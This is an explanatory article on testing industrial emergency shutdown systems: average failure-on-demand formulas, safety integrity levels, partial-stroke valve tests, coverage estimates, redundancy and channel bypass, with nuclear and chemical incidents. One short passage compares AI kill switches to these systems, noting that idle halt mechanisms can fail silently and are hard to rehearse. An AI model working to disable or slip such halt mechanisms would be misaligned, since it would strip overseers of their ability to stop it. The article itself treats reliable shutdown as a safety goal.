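# Testing emergency shutdown systems without causing the harm they prevent

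## Shutdown systems, hidden failures and the cost of a full test

An emergency shutdown system brings an industrial process to a safe state when a measured quantity, such as pressure or temperature, passes a set limit. Refineries, chemical plants, offshore platforms and nuclear reactors all have them. Engineers keep the shutdown system separate from the controls that run the plant from minute to minute because it must still work if those controls fail. The process industries formally call it a safety instrumented system.

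An emergency shutdown system is idle for most of its life. A demand, meaning a real event that requires a shutdown, may come once in ten years or never. When one comes, the system has to work the first time. The only direct way to find out beforehand whether it would work is to run it, which stops the plant.

### From sensor to valve

*Partial Stroke Tests*, by Nigri, Delle Site and colleagues, describes a typical case, a reactor in a pharmaceutical plant where technicians heat a mix of reagents with steam. The temperature can get out of control within minutes. If the pressure climbs too high, the ordinary control system tries to correct it, and the shutdown function is there in case that fails.

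A sensor measures the pressure in the reactor. A logic solver, usually a small dedicated computer, compares the reading with a fixed limit. While the reading is below the limit, the logic solver keeps current flowing to a solenoid, an electrically operated pilot valve that traps compressed air in the actuator of a much larger shutdown valve. The air holds the shutdown valve open, typically against a spring. When the reading passes the limit, the logic solver cuts the current, the solenoid vents the air, and the spring closes the shutdown valve and isolates the reactor. Engineers call the completed shutdown a trip and the shutdown valve, the part that physically acts, the final element.

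The designers chose to close the valve by cutting power, an arrangement called de-energise-to-trip, so that faults such as a power failure or a severed cable would also stop the plant rather than leave it unprotected. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009) points out that the same fault can be safe in one design and dangerous in another. Losing the hydraulic supply to an actuator, for example, is safe in a de-energise-to-trip design but dangerous if the valve needs energy to move.

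### Why faults in idle equipment stay hidden

An ordinary control valve moves all day, so if it jams, somebody notices. A shutdown valve stays open for months, sometimes years, and dirt and corrosion can jam it in that position. Product still flows and no reading changes, so the jammed valve looks exactly like a healthy open one.

This is a common way for such valves to fail. Nigri and colleagues went through one manufacturer's records for 10,000 valves, each with its actuator, in 2017. Customers sent back 479 with faults. Leaks of various kinds accounted for 287 of these, sticking for 176 and slow movement for 16. (The true number of failures was probably higher, since the manufacturer assumed that it heard about only 60% of them.)

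Other faults are obvious at once because they cause a spurious trip, a shutdown with no real danger behind it. The broken cable is an example. Hauge and colleagues sort failures by whether they impair the system's ability to shut the plant down when it must stop or its ability to leave the plant running when it is safe. Faults that cause spurious trips belong to the second group. Spurious trips interrupt production, force a restart and may send gas to the flare.

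A dangerous failure is a fault that would stop the system from working on demand. Automatic self-tests detect some of these faults, such as a signal that has drifted out of range or a disagreement between two sensors that should read the same. A *dangerous undetected failure* is one that neither the self-tests nor the operators notice, so it stays hidden until a test or a demand reveals it. Nearly all of the mathematics of shutdown testing concerns this class.

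Wear is only one source of such failures. Hauge and colleagues list several that people introduce during maintenance. A technician may override a function to work on it and forget to remove the override, or may leave the small isolation valve between a sensor and the process shut, so that a working sensor measures the pressure in a closed-off length of pipe.

### Proof tests and the standards that require them

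IEC 61511, the international standard for shutdown systems in the process industries, defines a proof test as a "periodic test performed to detect dangerous hidden failures" (quoted in Green and Bell, 2017, *Proof Testing*). If the test finds one, a repair should restore the system to as-new condition, or as close to that as is practical.

IEC 61511 is the process-sector version of IEC 61508, a broader standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems. The equivalent for nuclear power plants is IEC 61513. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and according to The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*, the third edition is due in early 2027. The main part of IEC 61511, IEC (2017), covers everything from the sensor to the final element and has a clause on proof testing; IEC (2026) still lists that version as current. In Britain the Health and Safety Executive (HSE)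 regulates major-hazard sites, and its *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* tells inspectors to use IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 as the benchmark of good practice.

According to the text quoted in Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, IEC 61511 requires the operator to calculate how likely the system is to fail when needed and to derive the test frequency from the result. Neither standard simply prescribes a yearly test. The calculation is short for a single component.

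### The average probability of failure on demand

Suppose a component suffers dangerous undetected failures at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a technician tests it every T hours. Suppose also that the test finds every such failure and that repair time is negligible.

If a component certainly works just after a test, the probability that it has failed by a time t later is 1 − e^(−λt). When λt is small (Green and Bell use 0.1 as the limit), this is very nearly λt. The probability of failure therefore climbs steadily from zero to about λT just before the next test, then returns to zero once the technician has tested the component and repaired any fault. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) plots this probability over many intervals as a saw-tooth.

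A demand can arrive at any point on the saw-tooth, so the useful figure is the average height over one interval. This is PFDavg, the average probability of failure on demand:

PFDavg ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = (1/T) × (λT²/2) = λT/2

A fault that arises between two tests arises, on average, half way between them, so it goes unnoticed for an average of T/2 hours. Faults arrive at rate λ, so the component spends a fraction λT/2 of its time broken without anybody knowing. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives this mean fractional downtime as a second definition of PFDavg, and it is probably the easier one to remember.

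With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, a dangerous undetected failure occurs on average once per million hours, or about once in 114 years. This order of magnitude is realistic. Lundteigen and Rausand use rates of one or two per million hours in several examples, and the manufacturer's data in Nigri and colleagues give about two per million hours for a valve with its actuator.

- With a test every year, T = 8,760 hours and PFDavg ≈ 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044.
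- With a test every five years, T = 43,800 hours and PFDavg ≈ 10⁻⁶ × 43,800 / 2 = 0.0219.

In terms of downtime, the valve with yearly tests is out of action for an average of 38 hours a year and the valve with five-yearly tests for eight days a year. (The straight-line approximation overstates the longer interval slightly. The exact average is 0.0216.)

The standards grade shutdown functions by PFDavg into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, each a tenfold step. Green and Bell give the bands for functions that rarely face a demand:

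| Safety integrity level | PFDavg | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The example is in SIL 2 with yearly tests and fails about one demand in 228, but the same hardware tested every five years is in SIL 1 and fails about one in 46. The grade changes at a test interval of 20,000 hours, a little under two years and four months. Green and Bell work through a similar case for a complete function with a failure rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in SIL 2 with yearly tests (0.0070) and in SIL 1 with tests every two years (0.014).

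A whole function fails if its sensor, logic solver or final element fails, so when the three failure probabilities are small they can be added together, as HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* shows. A valve at 0.0044 therefore uses nearly half of the SIL 2 allowance on its own. HSE also restricts the formula to functions that face a demand no more than about once a year, and adds a rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below one. Otherwise, a fault is likely to go undetected until the function is needed in a real emergency.

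A number like 0.0044 can't be trusted to two digits. The 61508 Association warns that the failure rates of similar components commonly vary by up to a factor of three either way with site conditions. Tripling λ in the example raises the result for the yearly test to 0.013, which is only SIL 1, while dividing λ by three lowers the result for the five-yearly test to 0.0073, which is SIL 2. The formula is much better for comparing two test schedules for the same valve than for predicting how that valve will behave.

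At low failure rates, nearly every test will pass. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour passes an average of about 56 yearly tests before failing one. At 10⁻⁶ per hour, the average is about 114. A technician could test the same valve every year for a whole career and never see it fail, so the test can seem like a waste of a day's production.

### Why plants avoid the full test

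The most realistic test would be to raise the pressure in the reactor past the limit and see whether the valve closes. But this creates the hazard that the system exists to prevent, and if the system is broken, the test causes the accident. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, say that deliberate process upsets of this kind are often infeasible "or even dangerous".

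So technicians simulate the emergency. Valve Magazine's *Are Your Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Tests Effective?* describes a procedure in which they isolate the sensor from the process, raise the pressure on the sensor alone until it passes the trip point, and check that the valve moves. This is much safer, but it can miss some failures. The valve may move and still leak when closed. It may also move too slowly, which technicians will miss unless they time it. The connection between the sensor and the process may have failed, and the test doesn't check it. Hauge and colleagues add that a valve may close in every test but lack the force to close against full process pressure. Something like this seems to have happened among the valves that Nigri and colleagues studied, where the manufacturer withdrew five because their actuators were too weak to turn the stem in emergency conditions.

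Even in the simulated version, closing the valve fully normally means taking the process offline, Nigri and colleagues note, so plants save this test for a turnaround, the planned shutdown for maintenance. Turnarounds used to happen every year, but better materials and maintenance have let companies schedule them every two years. The longer interval earns companies money but, by the formula above, doubles the PFDavg of any valve they test only during turnarounds.

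Restarting the plant after a test is a bigger worry than lost production. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) repeats an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. The estimate comes from a 1995 handbook that used loss data from 1992, but a 2010 study of refineries, which the CSB also cites, similarly found that half of the incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. At the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, in 2008, a runaway reaction blew up a pressure vessel and killed two people while operators were restarting a unit after a long outage. The CSB found that nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment before the restart. The figures cover startups of every kind and don't isolate restarts after a test, but each test that trips a running plant adds another startup.

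Without tests, the probability of a hidden failure keeps rising instead of dropping back as it does in the saw-tooth. The component with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour has an 8% chance of having failed after ten years and a 16% chance after twenty, with no sign of the failure in the control room.

Testing more often can also do harm directly. HSE notes that some tests expose workers to high pressure or to toxic and flammable materials, and a few destroy the equipment being tested. For example, the only way to find out whether a canister of explosion-suppressing powder will fire is to fire it. Nigri and colleagues warn that while technicians are working on a shutdown valve, the process runs without the valve's protection. People can also forget to remove an override or reopen an isolation valve during maintenance and testing, so a test meant to remove hidden failures can create a new one. The formula λT/2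 leaves out all these harms, so its result always improves as tests become more frequent.

The process industries have mostly responded by splitting the test into parts. They move a shutdown valve partway and back while the plant runs, check sensors and logic separately with the output blocked, and save the full shutdown test for the rare days when the plant is stopping anyway.

### Halting an AI system

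People who want a reliable way to stop an AI system now face the same difficulty. A halt mechanism is any means of stopping or restricting an AI system while it runs; newspapers and legislators call it a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also compares these mechanisms with safety instrumented systems. Its examples range from blocking one network address or disconnecting one chip to cutting off an entire data center, and it warns that broader actions may cause more collateral disruption. A halt mechanism would sit idle nearly all the time, so an expired credential or an out-of-date contact list could disable it without anyone noticing. A full rehearsal would cut off every customer who depends on the system. The briefing says that a shutdown order has to answer, among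 other questions, how anyone will evaluate and verify that the intervention worked.

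## Moving a shutdown valve part of the way

A technician can discover that a valve has jammed open without closing it fully, because a jammed valve can't begin to close. A partial-stroke test closes the valve part of the way and then reopens it while the plant keeps running. A plant can repeat this every month, whereas a full closure may have to wait years for a scheduled maintenance shutdown. The partial test misses some failures, though. Engineers disagree about how many it misses, and about whether a plant that uses it may postpone full tests or do without a second valve.

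### The test step by step

At Kristin, an oil and gas field off the Norwegian coast, two valves on the seabed protect a pipeline from excess pressure, and either can do so alone. Lundteigen and Rausand (2007) describe how operators test them in *The effect of partial stroke testing on the reliability of safety valves*. An operator requests the test from the control room, and the logic solver switches off its outputs, as it would in an emergency, typically for a few seconds. The solenoid begins to release the pressure that holds the valve open, and the valve starts to close. Once it moves, the logic solver switches its outputs back on, the pressure recovers and the valve returns to fully open. The operator checks on a screen that the valve left its end position and came back, or relies on an alarm that sounds if the valve fails to move or fails to return.

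Tests differ in how far they move the valve. Kriescher's doctoral thesis, *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes for Emergency Shutdown* (2025), gives 5% to 20% of full travel as typical. The plants that Nigri and colleagues followed turned the stem by at least 15 degrees, which is a sixth of full travel for a valve that closes in a quarter turn. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that the valve has to move far enough to show whether it is stuck, but not so far that it disturbs the process.

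The Kristin test gives little more than a pass or fail result. Operators can learn more by recording the valve's position and the pressure in the actuator throughout the test. If the pressure has to fall further than it did a year ago before the stem moves, friction is probably building up. If the pressure falls slowly, something may be obstructing the air line. According to Emerson's *Partial Stroke Test for Final Elements* (2018), a test with the company's digital valve controller can also detect misaligned stems, air leaks, worn bearings and broken springs. Operators would find some of these faults while the valve could still close.

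### Three ways to limit the movement

Until the valve reverses, the test is a real closure. If nothing stops the valve in time, it closes fully and the test becomes a spurious trip.

The oldest method is to block the valve physically. A technician fits a collar, a jack or a device called a jammer to limit how far the valve can travel. The technician then unplugs the solenoid by hand (Karte and Schäfer, *Control Valves With Diagnostic Functions in Safety-instrumented Systems*, 2012), and the valve moves until it meets the block. The test can trip the plant only if the block is badly fitted or gives way. The greater danger is that the valve may fail to close in a real emergency. Kriescher points out that the valve can't shut the process down while the block is in place, and a technician may forget to remove it. Using a jammer always breaks the rule in Control Global's *How to eliminate uncertainty,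 risk when performing partial stroke tests* that a partial test must never prevent the shutdown function from operating.

A timed pulse can move the valve part of the way without a block. The logic solver, or a technician using a switch at the valve, interrupts the current to the solenoid just long enough to start the movement. The valve can still close if a demand arrives during the test. This method also tests more of the real shutdown path, from the logic solver's output cards to the valve. But only the timing limits how far the valve moves. Kriescher describes a technician holding the switch too long and a solenoid that fails to reset when the current returns. Either fault can close the valve and stop the plant, although a redundant solenoid guards against the failed reset. In a sample failure analysis, Rausand and Lundteigen include a software timer that fails to reset, with the same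 result.

Fast valves make the timing harder. A valve that closes in two seconds at a steady speed covers 15% of its travel in 0.3 seconds. Emerson's *Diagnostic on Fast-Acting ESD Systems* warns that a partial test on a fast-closing valve could cause an unplanned shutdown. (Emerson sells a more precise way of testing such valves, so it has an interest in the warning.)

A digital positioner measures the valve's position and adjusts the air pressure to control it. It moves the valve to a preset position and back, recording position and travel time. Emerson, which makes these devices, says they greatly reduce the likelihood of moving the valve too far. But if the valve sticks and the positioner keeps lowering the pressure until the stem breaks free, the spring could throw the valve well past its target, so both the pressure and the position need limits. A false position reading could also cause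 an overshoot.

Control Global objects to using positioners for these tests at all, calling it "a blatant misapplication of technology". Positioners are single-channel devices, and manufacturers developed them for control valves, which make small movements all day. Positioner tests also differ in what they cover. Lundteigen and Rausand note that some vendors' packages use the existing solenoid, while others add a separate one for the test. Tests with a separate solenoid give better information about the valve, but the valve can pass every month while the solenoid that must vent the air in an emergency is jammed.

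### What the movement reveals and what it misses

Nigri and colleagues report a year of tests on 9,995 valves with their actuators. The plants ran a partial stroke, then a full stroke, then a full stroke under operating conditions, so the results show what each test missed.

The partial strokes found 62 failures, mainly stuck stems and plugged air lines. The full strokes found another 10, mainly slow closures caused by bent or crimped air lines. The full strokes under operating conditions found 21 more, mainly leaks through valve seats that chemicals had scarred. The partial strokes missed a third of these failures. After adjusting for unreported failures and comparing the results with the total failure rate, Nigri and colleagues conclude that partial tests reveal 60% of dangerous undetected failures. Adding the ordinary full stroke raises this to 70%, and adding the stroke under operating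 conditions raises it to 90%.

A partial-stroke test can't show whether a valve would seal, because the valve never reaches its seat. Emerson gives the example of a fluid that coagulates or polymerises at the seat while the valve is open, leaving a deposit that the test won't detect. If the fluid is toxic or flammable and the valve must shut tightly, Emerson says, the share of failures that the test reveals can be quite low.

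A partial test is also weak evidence that the actuator is strong enough. While a valve is nearly open, the pressure is about the same on both sides. As it closes, the pressure difference grows, pushes the ball or gate against its seat and increases the friction. An actuator can move the valve easily through the first 15% of its travel and then stall near the end. The valves that the manufacturer withdrew because their actuators were too weak might well have passed a monthly partial test for years.

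Moving the valve part of the way only partly tests whether it closes too slowly. A plant can time the first fifth of the valve's travel, as Kriescher notes, but this doesn't prove that the whole closure will be quick enough.

### The effect on the average probability of failure

Test coverage, written C, is the share of dangerous undetected failures, by failure rate, that a test would reveal. A partial test splits the failure rate λ into two parts. Failures that the partial test can find arise at a rate of Cλ and stay hidden for half the partial-test interval on average. All other failures arise at a rate of (1 − C)λ and stay hidden for half the full-test interval. Adding the two contributions gives

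PFDavg = (1 − C)·λ·T_full/2 + C·λ·T_partial/2

The valve in the running example, with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a full test every five years, has a PFDavg of 0.0219. Suppose the operator adds a partial test every month (730 hours).

- If C = 0.6, PFDavg = 0.00876 + 0.00022 ≈ 0.0090, which is in SIL 2.
- If C = 0.4, PFDavg = 0.01314 + 0.00015 ≈ 0.0133, which is still in SIL 1.

The valve reaches SIL 2 if coverage is above about 55%. In both cases nearly all of the remaining PFDavg comes from failures that the partial test can't find. Running the partial test more often does nothing about those, as the results for other intervals show:

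| Partial test | C = 0.4 | C = 0.6 | C = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0219 | 0.0219 | 0.0219 |
| Every year | 0.0149 | 0.0114 | 0.0079 |
| Every three months | 0.0136 | 0.0094 | 0.0053 |
| Every month | 0.0133 | 0.0090 | 0.0047 |
| Every hour | 0.0131 | 0.0088 | 0.0044 |

Partial tests can't lower the valve's PFDavg below (1 − C)·λ·T_full/2, however often they are done. With C = 0.4, the valve stays in SIL 1 even if the operator moves it part of the way every hour. HSE gives the example of a less reliable valve, with 0.016 dangerous failures a year and a full test every four years. Partial tests every three months lower its PFDavg from 0.032 to 0.015, but hourly partial tests would only lower it to 0.014. HSE's rule that demands should be much rarer than tests therefore applies to the full tests, not the partial ones.

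Figures from exida, a functional-safety consultancy, suggest that a full test also misses dangerous failures, although the formula still assumes that it finds everything the partial test missed. For a generic air-operated ball valve, exida gives a rate of 1,980 dangerous undetected failures per billion hours. A partial stroke would reveal 880 of them (44%) and a full stroke 1,188 (60%). The full stroke mostly finds the same stuck stems as the partial stroke, so adding it to partial tests reveals only 308 more failures and leaves 792 undetected.

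Rausand and Lundteigen note that such failures can stay hidden for the life of the equipment, unless a demand or a complete overhaul brings them to light. If the example valve had exida's proportions and an overhaul every twenty years, its PFDavg would be:

0.0002 (partial test) + 0.0034 (full test) + 0.0350 (overhaul) ≈ 0.039

Without partial tests it would be 0.048. The monthly tests would cut the total by only a fifth, and the valve would be in SIL 1 either way. According to Kriescher, many operators leave coverage out of their calculations and so in effect treat their full tests as perfect.

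A fault still has to be repaired after a partial test finds it. Lundteigen and Rausand put a typical repair on a platform at a few hours, but a seabed valve may wait weeks or months for a vessel or spare parts. *Reliability assessment for subsea HIPPS valves with partial stroke testing* extends the usual formulas to include this delay. In the running example with C = 0.6, a three-month wait would leave the valve broken and awaiting repair about 0.13% of the time, six times as long as the same faults stay hidden between monthly partial tests. The operators would know about the fault during the wait, though, and could stop production.

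### How engineers estimate coverage

Coverage determines whether the example valve is in SIL 1 or SIL 2, but engineers have to estimate it. In an early and influential estimate, Summers and Zachary wrote in 2000 that a partial test could reveal at most 70% of dangerous undetected failures and that each plant should adjust the figure to its own conditions. Emerson describes 70% as very common among consultants and engineering companies and treats it as the maximum for its own products. Kenexis, a consultancy, uses 70% for typical service, 60% for corrosive or otherwise severe service and 80% for very clean service. It calls these rules of thumb and recommends a detailed analysis when more depends on the answer.

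Lundteigen and Rausand tried to derive coverage from failure records. They judged how likely a partial test was to reveal each dangerous failure mode: 100% for slow operation, 95% for failure to close, 20% for external leaks and 0% for leaks through a closed valve. They then weighted these figures by how often each failure mode appeared in OREDA, a database of equipment failures in the oil and gas industry.

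The results ranged from 27% to 97%. Some of this reflects real differences between types of valve, but the estimate for a single type, gate valves in shutdown service on platforms, was 27% with records from 1988 to 1992 and 96% with records from 1993 to 1996. Given how the method works, leaks must have made up far more of the earlier failures. It is hard to believe that the valves changed so much in a few years, and differences in what people recorded seem at least as likely an explanation. Lundteigen and Rausand averaged the results most relevant to Kristin to get 62%, and used 60% in their calculations.

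In 2008 they published a more detailed procedure, which *Imperfect Proof-Testing* sets out with a worked example. It calculates coverage as

C = R × Σ (rᵢ × wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the share of dangerous undetected failures that belong to failure mode i, and rᵢ is how far a partial movement can reveal that mode. R is the reliability of the test itself, meaning how well the reported result reflects the valve's real condition. The example divides the failures as follows:

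| Failure mode | Share of failures (w) | Revealed by a partial stroke (r) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails to start moving | 32% | 100% |
| Starts but doesn't reach the end | 8% | 0% |
| Starts late | 16% | 100% |
| Takes too long to close | 24% | 70% |
| Leaks when closed | 20% | 0% |

The products add up to 0.648. An assessor finds R using a checklist of ten questions, including whether the plant has defined what counts as success and whether anyone inspects the test equipment. In the example, R is 0.89, so C is 0.648 × 0.89, or about 58%.

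This is better than picking a round number, because an outsider can see where the answer came from and challenge it, but it still depends on judgement. The most doubtful entry is probably the 70% for valves that take too long to close, since the test shows only the first part of the closure. If that entry were zero, C would fall to 43%, the PFDavg of the running example would rise from 0.0094 to 0.0126, and the valve would drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1. One expert's opinion about a single entry can therefore change the valve's SIL. The checklist is also generous, because a "no" in the example earns about half the credit of a "yes". A plant that answered "no" to every question would still have an R of about 0.5.

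*A Novel Approach to Estimating Proof Test Coverage for Emergency Shutdown Valves* (Kriescher, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) found that published estimates of proof test coverage agree only moderately and rest mostly on opinion. The starting point is an analysis in which an expert lists every spring, seal and bearing in the valve assembly, assigns a failure rate to each way it can fail, and estimates the chance that the test would reveal the failure. Coverage is the revealed failure rate divided by the total failure rate. But experts disagree about the inputs. Kriescher's thesis compares four databases and finds dangerous failure rates for a complete valve assembly ranging from about 200 to 2,500 per billion hours.

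Kriescher therefore also fed the experts' data into a fuzzy inference system, a set of if-then rules that use overlapping grades, such as "low" and "medium", instead of exact numbers. The two methods differed by up to 3% for full-stroke tests and up to 22% for partial-stroke tests. If those are percentage points, the larger gap is slightly wider than the one between C = 0.4 and C = 0.6.

The thesis reports a close fit for the fuzzy system, with an R² of 0.96. But much of the validation compares the system's output with the conventional analysis of the same experts' data, so a good fit mainly shows that the rules reproduce the experts' calculations. It can't show that the experts were right about the valves. Nigri and colleagues provide more persuasive evidence on this point because they started from faults that tests had found, although they too had to estimate how many failures went unreported.

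Putting several of these estimates into the running example, with monthly partial tests and a perfect full test every five years, gives the following:

| Estimate | Basis | C | PFDavg | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lundteigen and Rausand, lowest | Failure records, 1988–1992 | 27% | 0.0161 | SIL 1 |
| exida | Handbook failure rates | 44% | 0.0124 | SIL 1 |
| Rausand and Lundteigen, worked example | Checklist and judgement | 58% | 0.0094 | SIL 2 |
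| Nigri and colleagues | Tests on 9,995 valves | 60% | 0.0090 | SIL 2 |
| Summers and Zachary | Upper limit | 70% | 0.0068 | SIL 2 |
| Kenexis, very clean service | Rule of thumb | 80% | 0.0047 | SIL 2 |
| Lundteigen and Rausand, highest | Failure records, 1993–1996 | 97% | 0.0010 | SIL 2 |

Most of the middling estimates favour SIL 2, but two of them clear the 55% threshold by only a few points.

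### Fewer full tests

A plant can add partial tests to its existing schedule and become safer, or use them to justify fewer full tests and save money. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that adding a partial test every two months to a yearly full test would halve the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) of one valve at Kristin, from 0.0089 to 0.0044.

Kriescher cites a cost of about £17,000 for an hour of downtime at a process plant and assumes that a full test takes about four hours, so each test would cost roughly £68,000 in lost production. Chemical Processing's *Get full value from partial stroking* (2007) says that partial tests are meant to save money. It argues that they can extend the interval between manual full tests of SIL 1 functions from one or two years to five or more. Paul Gruhn, who wrote the article, worked for ICS Triplex, which the article lists among the sellers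 of partial-stroke equipment.

An accurate value of C matters much more when the operator extends the full-test interval than when the operator keeps it for extra safety. Suppose the example valve has a full test every year and a PFDavg of 0.0044. The operator adds monthly partial tests and believes that C is 0.6. Under the formula, the full test can then move to about every 2.4 years with no change in PFDavg. If C is really 0.4, the PFDavg will be 0.0064, nearly 50% higher than before, although the calculation on file still shows 0.0044. An operator who had kept the yearly full test would have expected 0.0020 and got 0.0028, which is still lower than the 0.0044 without partial tests.

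Failure rates may also change. Rausand and Lundteigen suggest that the failures that only full tests reveal, such as failing to close or seal completely, may become more frequent as full tests become rarer. But valve seats wear less if the valve closes less often, and regular small movements help keep the seals from sticking.

Kriescher concludes from the fuzzy system's results that plants could double both intervals, from six months to a year for partial tests and from one year to two for full tests. Doubling both intervals doubles both terms of the formula, so the proposal works only if a function already had that much margin or if the new coverage figures are good enough to show that the old calculation was too pessimistic. A method that differs from the conventional one by up to 22% for partial tests seems a weak basis for relaxing a schedule across a plant.

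### One valve or two

The dispute over the second valve is about whether a failure that a partial test can find counts as "detected". Under IEC 61508, the redundancy a function needs can depend on its safe failure fraction, which is the share of all failures that are either safe, or dangerous but detected. A higher fraction can let a designer reach the same SIL with one fewer valve.

Nigri and colleagues classify failures found by partial tests as detected. With their data, this raises the safe failure fraction from 80% to 92%, which they say is enough for a single valve to meet SIL 3. Gruhn likewise argues that one valve with partial tests can match two standard valves, and estimates that this saves tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars per assembly.

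Lundteigen and Rausand disagree. They show that the same accounting would raise the fraction at Kristin from 63% to more than 80%, and that an optimistic coverage of 75% would raise it above 90% and make the second valve unnecessary on paper. But they interpret the fraction as the chance that a failure is either safe or already known when it occurs. With a test every two months, a dangerous failure stays hidden for an average of one month, which they consider too long to call it detected. HSE also treats the partial test in its example as a proof test, not a diagnostic.

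The standards left open how often a test must run to count as diagnostic. When Lundteigen and Rausand asked vendors, system integrators and oil companies what counts as a diagnostic test, some said it should run with every cycle of the processor, others said once a day was enough, and others tied the frequency to how often they expected a demand. *Partial Stroke Testing of Automated Block Valves* (2017), a technical report from the International Society of Automation, contains no mandatory requirements, so it doesn't oblige anyone to settle the question. Lundteigen's *Safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (2009) argues that designers shouldn't use the safe failure fraction at all.

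The PFDavg formula avoids the question of what to call the failures, and it doesn't support the claim that one valve is as good as two. For two valves of which either can stop the flow, with full tests only, the approximate formula is

PFDavg ≈ (1 − β)²·(λT)²/3 + β·λT/2

Here β is the share of failures that disable both valves through a common cause. If β is 10%, two example valves with a full test every five years and no partial tests have a PFDavg of about 0.0027. One valve with monthly partial tests has a PFDavg of 0.0090 if C = 0.6, more than three times as high, and 0.0047 if C = 0.8. The single valve would have the lower PFDavg only if a large share of failures disabled both valves together.

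A second valve also protects against some faults that a partial test misses. If one valve's seat leaks or its actuator stalls against full pressure, the other may still stop the flow. The design at Kristin kept two valves in series, and the operators also ran partial tests.

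## Testing sensors and logic while the shutdown output is blocked

A partial-stroke test shows that the valve can start to close, but not whether the sensor would register a dangerous pressure or the logic solver would respond to it. Technicians can check both without moving the valve. They block the shutdown signal before it can reach the valve, feed a false reading into the system, and confirm that the logic calls for a trip. A plant can do this often without interrupting production. But testing the path in pieces can leave part of it untested, and technicians have to remember to unblock the signal afterward.

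### Overlapping pieces

For the steam-heated reactor described earlier, the tests might run as follows:

1. A technician shuts the isolation valve between the reactor and the pressure sensor, pumps up the pressure on the sensor by hand, and compares the reading in the control room with a calibrated gauge.
2. The technician blocks the logic solver's output so that the solenoid keeps its current. An electrical signal at the input then imitates a pressure above the limit, and a message on the screen confirms that the logic has called for a trip.
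3. On another day, the technician unplugs the solenoid by hand and watches the shutdown valve begin to close.

All three tests can pass on a system that would never shut the reactor down. The logic test ends at the message on the screen and the valve test starts at the solenoid, so neither tests the output switch inside the logic solver. If that switch has welded shut, it will keep feeding current to the solenoid even when the logic commands a shutdown. To cover the whole path, each test has to start at or before the point where the previous one ended. The technician could start the valve test from the logic solver's output instead of the solenoid plug.

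An untested part can have a higher probability of failure on demand than a tested part that fails more often. Suppose the output switch fails dangerously at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a tenth of the rate for the valve in the running example. If the switch goes untested for twenty years, its average probability of failure on demand is about 10⁻⁷ × 175,200 / 2 = 0.0088. That is twice the 0.0044 for the valve when it is tested yearly.

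Nuclear plants also test their protection circuits in pieces, and many have found gaps in those tests. In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the gaps found at Fermi 2 in Michigan. During a routine review in July 1994, staff noticed that one procedure tested the instrument side of a pump's starting circuit and another tested the electrical side, but no procedure tested the conductors between them. They kept looking and found more gaps every few months, in tests of circuits for the emergency diesel generators, the core spray system and the reactor protection system. In one case, several different signals could start a diesel generator, but the tests didn't check them separately.

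Between 1988 and 1993 the NRC had sent five notices about similar problems, yet more cases had turned up at several other plants. When plants tested the parts they had missed, most of the circuits worked, and the NRC knew of no case in which a gap in testing had made a safety system unavailable in a real event. It still asked every plant to check its procedures. Fermi's remedy included drawings that showed where one test ended and the next began.

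### Voting, and what protection remains during a test

Many shutdown functions have three sensors, each with its own wiring, and trip only if at least two of them read past the limit. Engineers call this arrangement two-out-of-three voting, and they call each sensor with its wiring a channel. A single faulty channel can neither prevent a trip nor cause one. Voting also makes testing easier, because a technician can drive one channel past its limit without stopping the plant, even when the final output isn't blocked.

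The protection that remains during the test depends on whether the technician bypasses the channel or sets it to the tripped state. A bypassed channel can't vote for a trip, so both of the other channels have to work. If the technician sets the channel to the tripped state instead, it already counts as one vote, and either of the others can complete the trip.

The difference is easy to calculate. If each channel has failed with a small probability p = λt, two-out-of-three voting fails when at least two channels have failed, which has a probability of about 3p². Averaged over a test interval T, this gives (λT)². With one channel in bypass, the function fails if either of the other two has failed, a probability of about 2p and an average of λT. With one channel tripped, it fails only if both of the others have failed, an average of (λT)²/3. For channels with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test,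 the results are:

| State of the third channel | Votes needed from the other two | PFDavg while in this state | Effect of one false signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In service | Any two of the three | 0.00008 | None |
| In bypass | Both | 0.0088 | None |
| Tripped | Either | 0.00003 | Plant trips |

Bypassing one channel makes the shutdown function more than a hundred times as likely to fail on demand, which is tolerable for an hour but much less so for a month. Putting the channel in the tripped state instead slightly improves protection but makes spurious trips more likely.

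In August 1979, a routine test of one protection channel helped to shut down two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida. While technicians were testing channel C of a protection function on Unit 4, a voltage spike produced a false signal on channel A, which completed the two-out-of-three vote. According to the NRC's *Reactor Trips at Turkey Point Units 3 and 4* (1979), Unit 4 tripped from full power and lost its outside electricity supply because the transformer that should have provided it was out of service for maintenance. The emergency system then shed non-essential loads, including equipment that Unit 3 shared. Unit 3 lost its indication of control rod positions, its turbine cut back automatically, and its reactor tripped on high pressure.

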